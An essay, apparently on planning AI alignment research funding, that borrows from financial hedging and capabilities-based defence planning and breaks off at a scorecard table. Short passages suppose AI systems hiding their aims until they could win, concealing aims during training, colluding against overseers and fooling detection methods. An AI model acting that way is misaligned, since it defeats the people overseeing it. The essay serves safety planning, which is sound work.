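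Ronald Lagnado, who had led the programme at CalPERS before moving to Universa, argued that investors should judge a hedge by its effect on the total portfolio, as Institutional Investor reported in *CalPERS CIO Called Out By Ex Head of Tail Risk Program*. Meng had asked the board to use the same test, but the two disagreed about the result. Universa prefers to cite a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33% in its hedge and the rest in the S&P 500. That portfolio gained 0.4% in March 2020, while the index lost 12.4%. This would require the hedge to have gained about 370%, not 3,612%. Universa must therefore have calculated the two returns on different amounts of capital, so the hedge's return alone is as poor a guide to its value as its yearly cost.

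A foundation could make CalPERS's benchmarking mistake by comparing a team that prepares for the case where alignment is hard with teams that improve current training methods. If alignment is easy, the first team will have little to show each year. The foundation would do better to compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the team, given the other work that funders support, although this is much harder to estimate than the value of a pension fund.

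The CalPERS case can't show whether such hedges are worth buying, because it includes only one crash. If the pandemic had begun five years later, CalPERS would have saved between $250 million and $1.25 billion in premiums, depending on whose figures are right, and ending the hedge might have looked prudent. Meng warned against "resulting bias", the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, but his warning also applies to the $11 billion he cited in his own defence, which came from the same few weeks.

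## Can a hedge against extinction pay out?

A pension fund that keeps its puts through a crash can use the payout to pay pensions. After human extinction there would be no pensioners to pay. This leads to a common argument against hedging:

- A hedge moves wealth from good outcomes into bad ones.
- Wealth is worthless after extinction.
- So no financial hedge covers extinction.

The opening premise is true of puts, and the claim about wealth is hard to dispute if everyone dies. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, build that claim into a model of asset prices. In the model, AI could end the link between people's wellbeing and what they own, either by killing everyone or by ending scarcity. In both cases an asset that pays out afterwards is worth nothing to its owner, so the two prospects affect prices in the same way.

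In Chen's model, AI shares are less valuable as a hedge against lost income if AI might cause extinction. If there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of dividends from AI companies as for a dollar from other companies. If a fifth of such leaps would cause extinction, they pay 1.7 times as much.

But the argument rules out only payouts that arrive after extinction. A hedge could still be useful if it paid out earlier.

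### Could a hedge pay out early?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such a hedge could pay out. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he quotes the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include earlier disasters, when people could cash in their put options. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strike prices far below the market and keeping the rest of one's portfolio in shares.

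One critic objected that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic was already worried, and that other people and the markets would notice too as problems such as cyberattacks multiplied. That is a good answer to anyone who expects visible warnings, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks a capable system would hide its aims until it could win. Cowen also assumes that the warnings would lower share prices, but AI companies could make record profits until the end.

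Cowen adds that people who buy puts out of their savings and then die suddenly have not had to consume less. A foundation that buys puts, however, can't spend that money on research that might have prevented the deaths.

Bond markets might also react early. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether or not they expected it to be aligned. People who expect to die soon, or to be much richer soon, have less reason to save. Someone who had bet on rising rates would profit if others came to share their fears, but also if others became more hopeful, so the bet could pay out in a world that needs no more alignment research. The bet could also lose money in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major AI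 model releases in 2023 and 2024.

A simpler way to get the money early is to borrow it. In one form of bet on extinction, a sceptic gives a foundation £10 million now, and the foundation pays back £20 million in ten years if people are still alive. The sceptic expects to earn about 7% a year. A foundation that sees a 30% chance of extinction by then expects to repay £14 million on average, or about 3.4% a year. Both could accept those terms. However, the foundation benefits only if it spends the money before the deadline, so the sceptic has to trust it to find another £20 million later.

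### Prevention needs no payout

Research on hard alignment avoids the problem because it is prevention rather than insurance. Economists usually draw this distinction as *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) does. Market insurance pays money after a loss. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Alignment research is self-protection, whereas a shelter that kept some people alive through a catastrophe would be self-insurance.

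*Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) defines precaution as a prudent, temporary activity for an imperfectly understood risk. A small hard-alignment programme also fits that description if the funder plans to expand or close it once it is clearer how hard alignment is.

Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers losses that money can compensate for. Cook and Graham pointed out that it omits irreplaceable things, which have no perfect substitute on the market. Few parents insure a child's life for anything close to what the child means to them, because a payout could not bring the child back. They may still pay a great deal to keep the child safe. Extinction is the extreme case, since protection against it may be worth almost any sum even though insurance against it is worth nothing.

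More risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, but they choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. Hofmann describes this standard result, which builds on work by Dionne and Eeckhoudt in 1985, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*.

For example, a household with £100,000 could lose £80,000. A safety device costs £10,000 and lowers the chance of the loss by 15 percentage points, which reduces the average loss by £12,000. The table compares a household that cares only about its average wealth with one that values wealth logarithmically, so that each halving of its wealth is equally bad.

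| Chance of loss without and with the device | Value of buying it if indifferent to risk | Value of buying it if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 16% and 1% | £2,000 | about £10,700 |
| 60% and 45% | £2,000 | about −£4,600 |

If the device fails, the household has £10,000 left instead of £20,000. The risk-averse household minds this more, and a failure is much more likely in the second row. This drawback disappears with extinction. If a foundation pays for research and everyone dies anyway, nobody is worse off because the foundation has less money, so the cost of the research matters only if people survive.

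### Risk aversion when there are only two outcomes

Investors diversify mainly because they dislike risk, and it is tempting to recommend a varied research portfolio for the same reason. This doesn't work if the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction. If P is the chance of survival and u is the value someone places on an outcome, then:

expected utility = P × u(survival) + (1 − P) × u(extinction) = u(extinction) + P × [u(survival) − u(extinction)]

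Anyone who prefers survival to extinction and maximises expected utility should choose the plan with the highest chance of survival, P, however cautious or reckless they are. A risk-averse person might prefer £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing, but that preference needs a middle outcome, and there is none between survival and extinction.

Imagine that a funder can put everything into research for the easy world or divide the money between the two worlds.

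| Plan | Chance of survival if alignment is easy | Chance of survival if alignment is hard | Overall, if the hard world has a 20% chance | Overall, if it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-world research only | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| Mixed research | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 87.5% |

The mixed plan's results vary less between the two worlds, but a cautious funder should compare the plans by their overall chance of extinction. If the hard world has a 20% chance, the mixed plan leaves a 10% chance of extinction instead of 8.8%, so the funder should reject it. At 30%, the mixed plan is slightly better because its overall chance of extinction is lower. Someone who dislikes unknown odds for their own sake could prefer the mixed plan in both cases, but they would not be maximising expected utility.

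Funders still have good reasons to spread their money, and one is diminishing returns. A theory might have a 40% chance of success with £100 million and a 30% chance with £50 million. If a funder gives £50 million to each of two independent theories, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If the two theories would succeed or fail together, that chance is only 30%, and the funder should give the full £100 million to one of them. Another reason is that small grants to several teams can show which of them deserves a large one. Both reasons apply equally to a funder who is indifferent to risk.

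Risk aversion matters again if some catastrophes leave survivors. One policy might carry a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise no harm. Another might carry a 3% chance of extinction and a 22% chance of a disaster that kills half of all people. On average, 90% of people survive under the first policy and 86% under the second. Someone who counts every life equally prefers the first, but someone who thinks losing the last half of humanity is much worse than losing the first half may prefer the second.

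Good outcomes can also differ. Slower development might make survival more likely but leave people poorer. The right choice then depends on how much people who are already rich value extra wealth, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Risk aversion can therefore affect how fast AI should be developed, even though it doesn't affect how a funder should divide a fixed research budget when only survival is at stake.

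### Lessons from repeated bets

Gamblers have a different reason to hold money back, because they bet repeatedly. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake each time on a favourable bet that is offered many times. His rule is to stake the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that share is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. The table shows what happens to £100 over 100 such bets.

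| Share staked on each bet | Money left after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £749 | £5,050 |
| 50% | £3 | £1.4 million |
| 100% | £0 | £8.3 billion |

Staking everything gives by far the highest average, but only because of a tiny chance of winning 100 times in a row. In practice the gambler goes broke within a few bets. Over a long series, the proportion of wins settles near 60%, and the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed share.

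After a single bet, the Kelly bettor has £120 or £80, and the bettor who stakes everything has £200 or nothing. Long-run growth can't determine which is better, because there is no long run. People who value money logarithmically will stake 20% even on one bet, but their reason is how they value money, not long-run growth. The same limit applies to the earlier example of money-losing puts that left an investor richer after 20 years. And when the risk is extinction, no one can stake a fifth of humanity and keep the rest in reserve.

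Kelly's warning against ruin is still useful where the danger recurs. If each new generation of AI systems carries a 1% risk of extinction, the risk over 20 generations is 18%. At 0.2% each, it is 4%. A government that approved every system with a 1% risk might therefore take a reckless total risk, even if each decision seemed reasonable.

However, the rule does worse than the simple comparison of survival chances because it cannot rank plans that all carry some risk of extinction. If extinction counts as zero wealth, its logarithmic value is minus infinity, which brings back the problem with unlimited losses.

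The rule applies more directly to a foundation's own money, because the foundation makes many grants. If it spends everything on the first promising theory, it can't fund a better one later. But unlike a gambler, who can stop early and keep the winnings, a foundation gets no benefit from money it still holds when extinction happens, so it should hold back less as the deadline gets closer.

### Investing in what you fear

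A foundation can also invest the money it holds back so that it has more to spend if the danger grows. Roth Tran (2015) named this mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. Roth Tran argues that a charity fighting lung cancer might do better to buy extra tobacco shares, although many charities refuse to own shares in companies whose business they oppose. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, giving the charity more money when more people need its help. A funder of alignment research could similarly hold assets that rise when AI advances quickly.

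In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its endowment. An unexpected event then changes both the level of a harmful activity and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends everything on reducing the harm. Extra shares in the harmful business are a useful hedge only if money does more good when the problem is worse. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit meets this condition, because it helps more people when more people smoke. The foundation must also consider whether the shares have a lower expected return and how they move with the rest of the market.

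Alignment research may not meet that condition. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* takes its principle from Holden Karnofsky, who advised investors to have more money in worlds where money is more valuable. If rapid AI progress leaves too little time for research to succeed, money is worth more when progress is slow, and the funder should avoid AI shares or even bet against them.

The researcher Michael Dickens turned the idea into a portfolio rule in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*. In one version, the remaining harm is proportional to the size of the problem divided by the money available, so doubling the problem doubles the harm and doubling the money halves it. The best share of wealth to put in the hedge is then:

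share in the hedge = (ρ × σ_b) / (γ × σ_h)

Here ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the problem, σ_b is how unpredictable the problem is from year to year, σ_h is the volatility of the hedge, and γ is the funder's risk aversion. The hedge is an investment such as oil shares, combined with a bet against the wider market so that only the oil-specific gains and losses remain. The model assumes that:

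- the investments do not themselves make the problem worse
- the funder ignores what other donors own
- the hedge earns nothing on average

In 2022, Dickens applied this approach to AI. He estimated σ_b from industry revenues, AI models' scores on standard tests, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. His estimates ranged from about 4% to 20% and averaged about 14% with the three methods weighted equally. With a σ_h of 18% and a γ of 2, a correlation of 0.5 would justify putting about 19% of the portfolio in the hedge, and a correlation of 0.2 would justify about 8%.

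Dickens found low correlations. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns averaged 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 once he removed market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, so a fund of chip companies was hardly a better hedge than an ordinary index fund. He thought 0.5 was about the most anyone could achieve.

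He concluded that most AI safety donors should not put their next pound into such a hedge, because they would usually gain more from diversifying better and borrowing to invest more. If a diversified portfolio with borrowed money is expected to return five percentage points a year more than AI shares, the shares have to do five points better than expected to match it. Even if AI advances unexpectedly fast, the diversified portfolio might leave the donor with more money.

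Hedging did come out ahead when Dickens assumed unpredictable progress, a strong correlation and modest returns on the alternative, and he thought it was probably right for investors who cannot borrow. In another version, where the funder invests until advanced AI arrives, he found no plausible assumptions that favoured hedging. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not hedge in this way.

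The weakest part of the model is its formula for what money achieves. Dickens said he had little justification for it, and it makes harm rise smoothly with AI progress. If research either solves the problem in time or does not, extra money helps only if the field would otherwise fall just short. His data are also a problem, because the comparison of share prices with AI test results ends in 2021, before ChatGPT. AI is now a much larger part of chip companies' business, so their shares may follow its progress more closely.

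Another objection is that, as *AI stocks could crash* points out, the wealth of many AI safety donors already moves with AI shares. Good Ventures, a large foundation, still seems to hold Meta shares, and other donors have stakes in Anthropic. The field may therefore already own more of this hedge than the formula recommends, which strengthens the case against buying more. A crash would also reduce funding for alignment research. The research would be less urgent if prices fell because AI progress had slowed, but the danger would be no smaller if they fell because interest rates had risen.

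### Can money that arrives late still buy research?

A mission hedge is worth having only if the foundation can turn the gains into research before the deadline. Suppose it has £10 million to spend on research today or invest in AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will be worth £30 million in a few years, but little time will remain. If research output grows with the square root of spending, three times the money achieves √3 ≈ 1.73 times as much. The shares are the better choice in that world only if late research is at least 1/1.73, or about 58%, as effective as the same spending today. If the shares rise tenfold, about 32% is enough.

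Whether late research can reach that level depends on what the money has to buy. A foundation can quickly pay for computing power or keep an existing team together, but training people in a new theory is slow. If each step of that theory depends on the one before, ten teams may be no faster than one. Late money could achieve much more if AI systems were doing most of the research by then, but the funder would have to trust the work of the kind of system it was trying to make safe.

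The foundation might also be slow to get its money out. A large stake in a private company can take months to sell, and a rush of frightened sellers could wipe out the gains first.

A mission hedge therefore works better alongside a small research programme than instead of one. If AI shares rose from £50 million to £100 million as progress accelerated, they would pay for the £100 million expansion in the earlier example, and the small programme would already have trained people to run it.

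However, AI share prices reflect how much money investors expect AI to make, not how hard AI is to align. If progress is fast and alignment is easy, the foundation will be rich when it has little need to expand the programme. If alignment is hard but progress is slow, the programme may have decades to find a solution, but the shares will not have paid for its expansion.

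## How do defence planners choose forces without knowing the enemy?

A funder who buys AI shares as a hedge may be prepared for the wrong danger. Defence ministries run the same risk, because a weapon can take a decade to develop and may then be used in a war that nobody predicted. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's Senate confirmation hearing for US defence secretary in March 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year, and Cheney had to respond with forces that his predecessors had ordered.

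Capabilities-based planning is a way of choosing forces without knowing the enemy. Paul Davis, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the most widely used definition in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Planners accept that the future is uncertain and seek capabilities that suit "a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", within a budget that forces them to choose. A capability here is the means to carry out a task to a given standard in given conditions. The task might be stopping an army within 100 km at short notice, and an aircraft would be only part of the means to do it.

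### Planning for one detailed war

For nearly four decades from 1961, the Pentagon sized its forces against what Davis calls a bounding threat, an enemy so demanding that forces able to defeat it should be able to handle anything else. Planners described the threat in a "point scenario", which fixed the enemy, the amount of warning, the size of each army and the date American units would arrive.

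Defence secretaries knew they would also use the forces in other wars. Davis thinks the shortcut worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon planned instead to fight Iraq and North Korea at about the same time, and assumed that each would have larger forces than seemed likely.

Making the enemy larger did not produce a worst case, because a large army takes time to assemble, which gives the defender warning. A smaller attack without warning might be harder to stop. The scenarios also assumed convenient circumstances, such as well-stocked bases nearby. Davis concluded that no single scenario can test every capability a force might need.

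Davis calls the common contrast between capabilities-based and "threat-based" planning a red herring, because both kinds of planner study threats and need concrete scenarios to think clearly. He objected to relying on one or two scenarios as if they were the only wars that could happen. *A Guide to Capability-Based Planning (CBP)* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez et al., 2019) advises foreign defence ministries to plan against specific threats if their country understands its threats well enough to describe them in a few scenarios, and to use capabilities-based planning if its threats are varied and uncertain.

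### From a list of wars to one mission

Planners using Davis's method begin with a list of plausible wars. His own list of 15 includes an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. The list broadens planners' thinking, but a name such as "Iraq invades Kuwait" leaves out most of what would decide the war.

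The next step is to vary the assumptions inside each scenario. Davis sorts them into six groups:

- how the war began, who is allied with whom and how much warning there was
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight
- terrain and weather
- the assumptions of the planners' own model, such as how fast an army moves

The scenario space contains every possible combination of assumptions. If planners chose one assumption from each of the six groups and tried five values for each, they would have 5⁶ = 15,625 versions of a single war. They therefore explore the space using simple models with only a few variables, and use detailed models for selected cases.

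A defence secretary doesn't need to list every capability these wars would require, because the armed services will develop most of them without prompting. The air force, for example, will work on controlling the air anyway. Davis suggests concentrating on a few demanding missions that matter in many scenarios and that the services might neglect. He lists seven, the first of which is to halt an invading army early.

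Davis sets an illustrative target of stopping the invaders within 100 km, which is roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so it would cover that distance in one to two and a half days. Most of the defence must therefore be ready when the invasion begins.

The mission has four components:

- getting forces and supplies to the region
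- setting up command, communications and surveillance
- destroying or avoiding the enemy's air defences
- attacking the advancing army

If any of these components fails, the mission fails. There may be several ways to provide each one. For example, aircraft can get past air defences by destroying them, by being hard to detect or by firing from out of range. Davis would set a requirement for each component and let the services propose the equipment.

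### Testing forces across the scenario space

A simple formula shows how the components interact. Suppose aircraft alone have to stop the invasion:

distance the army advances = V × [T + Z/(N × k)]

V is the army's speed, T is the number of days before aircraft can attack it, and Z is the number of armoured vehicles they must destroy to stop it. N is the number of aircraft, and k is the number of vehicles each aircraft destroys per day. The table uses values from Davis's study, but the formula is simpler than his model because it leaves out reinforcements.

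| Defending force | 35 km a day, stops after losing 1,000 vehicles | 70 km a day, stops after losing 1,000 | 35 km a day, stops after losing 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft, 4 vehicles each per day, 5-day delay | 263 km | 525 km | 438 km |
| 200 aircraft, 4 vehicles each per day, 5-day delay | 219 km | 438 km | 306 km |
| 100 aircraft, 4 vehicles each per day, 1-day delay | 123 km | 245 km | 298 km |
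| 200 aircraft, 4 vehicles each per day, 1-day delay | 79 km | 158 km | 166 km |
| 200 aircraft, 8 vehicles each per day, 1-day delay | 57 km | 114 km | 101 km |

Even against the easiest opponent, the first force misses the 100 km target by a wide margin. Doubling the number of aircraft and cutting the delay from five days to one would meet the target, but neither change is enough alone. If the air defences hold out for five days, no number of aircraft can meet the target, because even the slower army will have advanced 175 km before the first attack.

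In Davis's fuller model, reinforcements arrive every day, and about 100 aircraft can meet the target if everything else is favourable. A fast enemy or a long delay still makes success impossible. Bombing bridges and other choke points might slow the army to 35 km a day, and the army might stop after losing 1,000 vehicles if its soldiers were poorly motivated, but planners can't count on either.

Davis judges a force by the range of circumstances in which it succeeds rather than by how much better it does in a standard case. He argues that a small American force able to deploy very quickly would do well on this test, because it could make early intervention possible in many cases where existing forces would arrive too late.

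This kind of judgement depends on where planners set the target. At 100 km, the last two forces in the table each succeed against only one of the three opponents. At 115 km, the last force succeeds against all three, while the one above it still succeeds against only one. Davis accepts that the right target is arguable, so planners should check whether a small change would alter their choice.

### Choosing within a budget

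Testing shows what each force can do, but the Pentagon also has to compare spending on the early-halt mission with everything else it could buy. Davis does this with a scorecard. In his example, for which he invented all the scores and costs, the existing force scores 5 out of 10 in each of four categories: two classes of war, the management of the armed forces, and the effect on allies and potential enemies. The first class of war has a weight of one-third, the second one-sixth, and the other two categories a quarter each.

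| Option | First class of war | Second class of war | Overall score | Cost ($ million) | Gain in score per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guided bombs | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 50 | 23 |
| Permanent joint headquarters | 7 | 7 | 6.8 | 250 | 7.0 |
| Support units for independent brigades | 6 | 8 | 7.1 | 300 | 6.9 |
| One more squadron of F-22 fighters | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 600 | 1.9 |
| Smaller command and surveillance package | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
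| Larger command and surveillance package | 8 | 8 | 7.0 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

The last column shows each option's improvement on the existing force divided by its cost. Davis divides the whole score by the cost, which ranks the options in the same order. The bombs and the fighters have identical scores in all four categories, but the fighters cost 12 times as much. A budget of $600 million would buy either the fighter squadron or all three of the options above it.

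Two of those options would help halt an invasion. Small guided bombs would let each aircraft destroy more vehicles, and a permanent headquarters would have commanders ready on the first day. Davis notes that cheap items like these can go unfunded because no branch of the armed forces champions them.

The order also depends on the weights. The bombs would still come first if only the first class of war mattered, but would add nothing if only the second did. The headquarters would come second in both cases, which makes it a safer choice for people who disagree about what kind of war to expect. Davis recommends repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view and looking for options that do well in all of them.

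He doesn't think planners can decide how much of a capability to buy by multiplying the probability of each war by the losses it would cause. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is ready to fight them, so cutting forces because a war is unlikely could make it more likely.

### Units that can work in new combinations

Planners who don't know which war is coming also need forces that commanders can combine in different ways. Davis compares them to a builder's standard bricks and pipes, which can go into many different houses. Halting an army might take long-range bombers, missiles fired from ships and army helicopters, and the mix would depend on the enemy and the place.

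The US Marine Corps already works this way, and Davis says marines dislike being asked to define a Marine Expeditionary Brigade because its make-up depends on the mission. Army brigades were less flexible because the army saved money by keeping many support units at the level of the division, which contains several brigades. Sending one brigade abroad could take so many of these units that the rest of the division could hardly operate. Giving each brigade its own support would make the army more flexible but cost more.

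Commanders also need practice in combining forces from different services. The American invasion of Panama in 1989 did this well, but only after months of planning. Commanders would not have that much time against an army advancing 70 km a day.

### What the Pentagon did with the method

The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in its Quadrennial Defense Review of 30 September 2001, a regular review of strategy and forces. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted planners to focus on how an enemy might fight rather than on who or where it might be. According to Taliaferro and colleagues, Australia, Canada, Colombia and the United Kingdom have also used versions of the method.

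The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a committee report advising the US Navy, adopted Davis's definition. It described how the armed services had often used point scenarios to protect their existing forces and to argue for equipment they already wanted. The committee wanted the services to start from the task, compare several ways of doing it, and test each in a broad range of circumstances. It warned that large, complex models could not cover enough cases.

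In a 2012 review for RAND, Davis identified several mistakes in how the Pentagon had applied the method. He wrote that some officials had at first refused to discuss scenarios with named adversaries, and that planners often never got around to choosing what they could afford. Both mistakes contradicted his original account, which treats scenarios and budgets as essential.

Congress then asked for an independent study of the Pentagon's analysis. In that study, *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, Davis (2016) found that detailed scenarios had gradually returned. Policy staff would describe a possible war and its many uncertainties. Military staff then wrote a plan for fighting it based on one narrow set of assumptions, and analysts turned the plan into data for a large computer model. Testing a different assumption could require a new plan and new data, so analysts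 rarely did it. Some officials said a scenario and its baseline analysis could take 18 months.

In 2011 the Pentagon office that ran the large models disbanded its modelling group because the office's director thought the work did not help leaders with their hardest decisions. The armed services objected that they needed common data and assumptions. Davis thought both sides had a point. He proposed replacing each detailed scenario with a "spanning set", a few simple test cases chosen so that a force able to handle them all could probably handle the cases in between. For the early-halt mission, the set might include a small surprise attack and a large attack with more warning.

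By then the Pentagon had already begun to plan against named opponents again. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2009 that Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, was planning mainly against specific, current dangers. General James Mattis suggested that the move away from threat-based planning might have reduced public support for the armed forces. As defence secretary, Mattis issued the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main priority. The 2022 strategy made China the top priority.

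Planners can name a rival without repeating the mistake of preparing for a single point scenario. A war with China could start with a blockade, a missile attack or an invasion, with or without warning, and planners could explore those possibilities as Davis recommends.

### Can planning for uncertainty rank anything?

Michael Pietrucha, an American colonel, called the Pentagon's approach "intellectually lazy" in USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), because it let planners avoid studying a real adversary. Treverton, Patterson and Wachendorf make a more fundamental criticism in *Defense Planning for Threats, Not Capabilities* (2017). They argue that uncertainty can justify almost any purchase, since someone can always imagine a war in which a weapon would be useful, and so the armed services can keep buying what they have always wanted.

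Treverton and colleagues support this with Davis's remark that nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year on general insurance against the abstract possibility of some threat. But Davis was explaining that capabilities-based planning is not insurance of that kind. He would make planners choose within a budget, so that a weapon has to be more useful for its cost than the alternatives. In his scorecard, an imagined war in which more F-22s would help is not enough to justify another squadron.

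That answers the claim that the method cannot rank options, but the ranking depends on the scores and weights, and people who want a particular weapon can argue for weights that favour it. Davis's 2002 study also largely leaves out how much of the scenario space to cover. A scorecard can show which option is the better buy without showing how large the budget should be. *Military capabilities and the strategic planning conundrum* cites Kendall, who similarly concluded in 2002 that the method could provide tools for a future war but was of little use in deciding the size and shape of forces.

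Treverton and colleagues suggest that more attention to immediate threats might have prevented the purchase of the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship that proved vulnerable. They contrast it with the armoured vehicles that the Pentagon bought quickly once mines became a clear danger in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon could respond to that danger after it appeared, but some weapons take too long to develop, so planners have to start earlier and guess what the threat will be.

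### Did the method lead to better forces?

The best evidence for capabilities-based planning comes from before it had that name. In 1979 Davis was the lead author of a Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf, where the United States then had almost no forces. The study led to ships that carried equipment for three marine brigades, and to a task force that became US Central Command. Davis says the planners deliberately avoided tailoring these forces to one scenario. The United States used them against Iraq in 1991.

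This is Davis's account of his own work, and the example is ambiguous. In 1979 the planners used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as their illustrative scenario. They later shifted their attention to defending Iran, so the forces did prove useful beyond the scenario of the moment, but the planners had also identified the right war at the start. The stealth fighters that Cheney used in the same war could equally be a success for the older method, because the programme began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union was still the bounding threat.

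*Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that events after 2001 proved Davis right to worry about narrow scenarios. The United States invaded Iraq rather than responding to an Iraqi attack, then fought a long counter-insurgency that the old plans had not covered. This is strong evidence against the two-war scenario, but it doesn't show that capabilities-based planning prepared the armed forces any better. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival among the surprises, and both came after the Pentagon had adopted the method.

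Davis's 2002 list of wars included an invasion to change a hostile regime and an attack on terrorists in Afghanistan. Neither that list nor his seven priority missions included a long occupation. He offered both lists only as illustrations, but the omission matters because testing a force in thousands of cases does not protect against a kind of war that nobody listed.

RAND's 2012 review says that the Pentagon's use of capabilities-based planning had "major effects", but does not measure them. Measuring them fairly would be hard because, although the Pentagon adopted the method in 2001, Davis found that its analysts kept using a few detailed scenarios. The record since then is therefore better evidence of how difficult the method is for a large organisation to follow than of what it would achieve if followed.

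## What would an alignment research portfolio planned this way look like?

A funder applying capabilities-based planning to alignment would list the scenarios in which its research might have to work, as a defence ministry lists the wars its forces might have to fight. The other planning steps also have counterparts in alignment funding.

| Defence planning | Alignment research |
|---|---|
| A possible war, with its warning time, terrain and forces | A possible world, with its alignment difficulty, speed of AI progress and type of failure |
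| A mission, such as halting an invasion early | A task, such as detecting a model with hidden aims |
| Components of the mission, all of which must work | Methods, tools and people that must all be ready |
| Units that commanders can combine in new ways | Skills and infrastructure that are useful in several worlds |
| A scorecard of options within a budget | A scorecard of research programmes within a budget |

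It helps to separate alignment difficulty into easy, middle and hard worlds. On Martin's scale, the easy world covers levels 1 to 3. The middle world covers levels 4 to 7, where people need better supervision or experiments on dangerous systems. The hard world covers levels 8 and 9, where they need a new theory or a replacement for deep learning.

AI progress might be fast or slow in each of these worlds. Systems might also fail by pursuing a crude version of what people wanted, hiding their aims during training, or colluding against the people overseeing them. Three difficulties, two speeds and three types of failure make 18 combinations. A few are nearly contradictory, such as an easy world full of deceptive systems, but the others matter. For example, a method that needs three more years of work could be enough in a world of medium difficulty if progress is slow, but useless if it is fast.

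Just as Davis left out missions that the armed services would prepare for without prompting, a funder could leave out tasks that AI companies will work on anyway. It might keep, for example, the task of detecting a model with hidden aims in time to stop its release. That task would need a standard, like Davis's 100 km. For example, testers might have to catch 90% of such models within a month while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of safe ones.

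### Every component has to work

This task has at least five components:

- models to practise on, which researchers have deliberately given hidden aims
- a method that detects those aims
- access to the new model and enough computing power to test it
- people who can run the tests and interpret the results
- someone with the authority to delay the release

If each component independently has an 80% chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Making the detection method certain to work would raise this only to 41%, and the chance is zero if nobody can delay the release.

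Access to models could be the weakest component for independent researchers. Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security.

As in the early-halt mission, there may be several ways to provide one component. A tester might look for inputs that make the model misbehave, or monitor the model's internal activity for signs of deception. If each method has a 60% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 84%, but that chance stays at 60% if any model that can fool one method can also fool the other.

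Some methods also depend on research in another field. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check alone. Theorists might prove that debate is safe once neither system can gain by arguing differently, but Resolution points out that such a proof is useless if practical training never reaches that state. A funder who paid for the theory of debate but not for research into how models learn could end up with an incomplete method.

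Testing the parts separately may not reveal such a gap. Davis compares missions to software modules that engineers can test without the rest of the program, such as a routine that calculates the boiling point of water. But he warns that the few interactions between modules can be crucial and have caused large engineering projects to fail.

### Skills and tools for several worlds

Some research is useful at many levels of difficulty. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the techniques for harder levels include those for easier ones, so AI-assisted supervision would probably still use models trained on human ratings. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings are even more flexible. They are part of the solution at level 6 and help researchers run experiments at level 7. If alignment is impossible, they could help show this.

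Secure computing facilities, collections of practice models and good research engineers are similarly flexible, more so than knowledge of a single theory. But a funder who bought only flexible tools might have nothing that worked in the hard world. Martin thinks difficulty jumps between levels 5 and 6 and again between levels 7 and 8, so tools that work below a jump may not be enough above it.

### A scorecard for three programmes

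The scorecard below compares three research programmes of equal cost in an easy world (probability 0.5), a middle world (0.3) and a hard world (0.2). Each score is illustrative and gives the number of percentage points by which a programme would lower the chance of catastrophe in that world.

| Programme | Easy world | Middle world | Hard world | Expected value | Largest regret |
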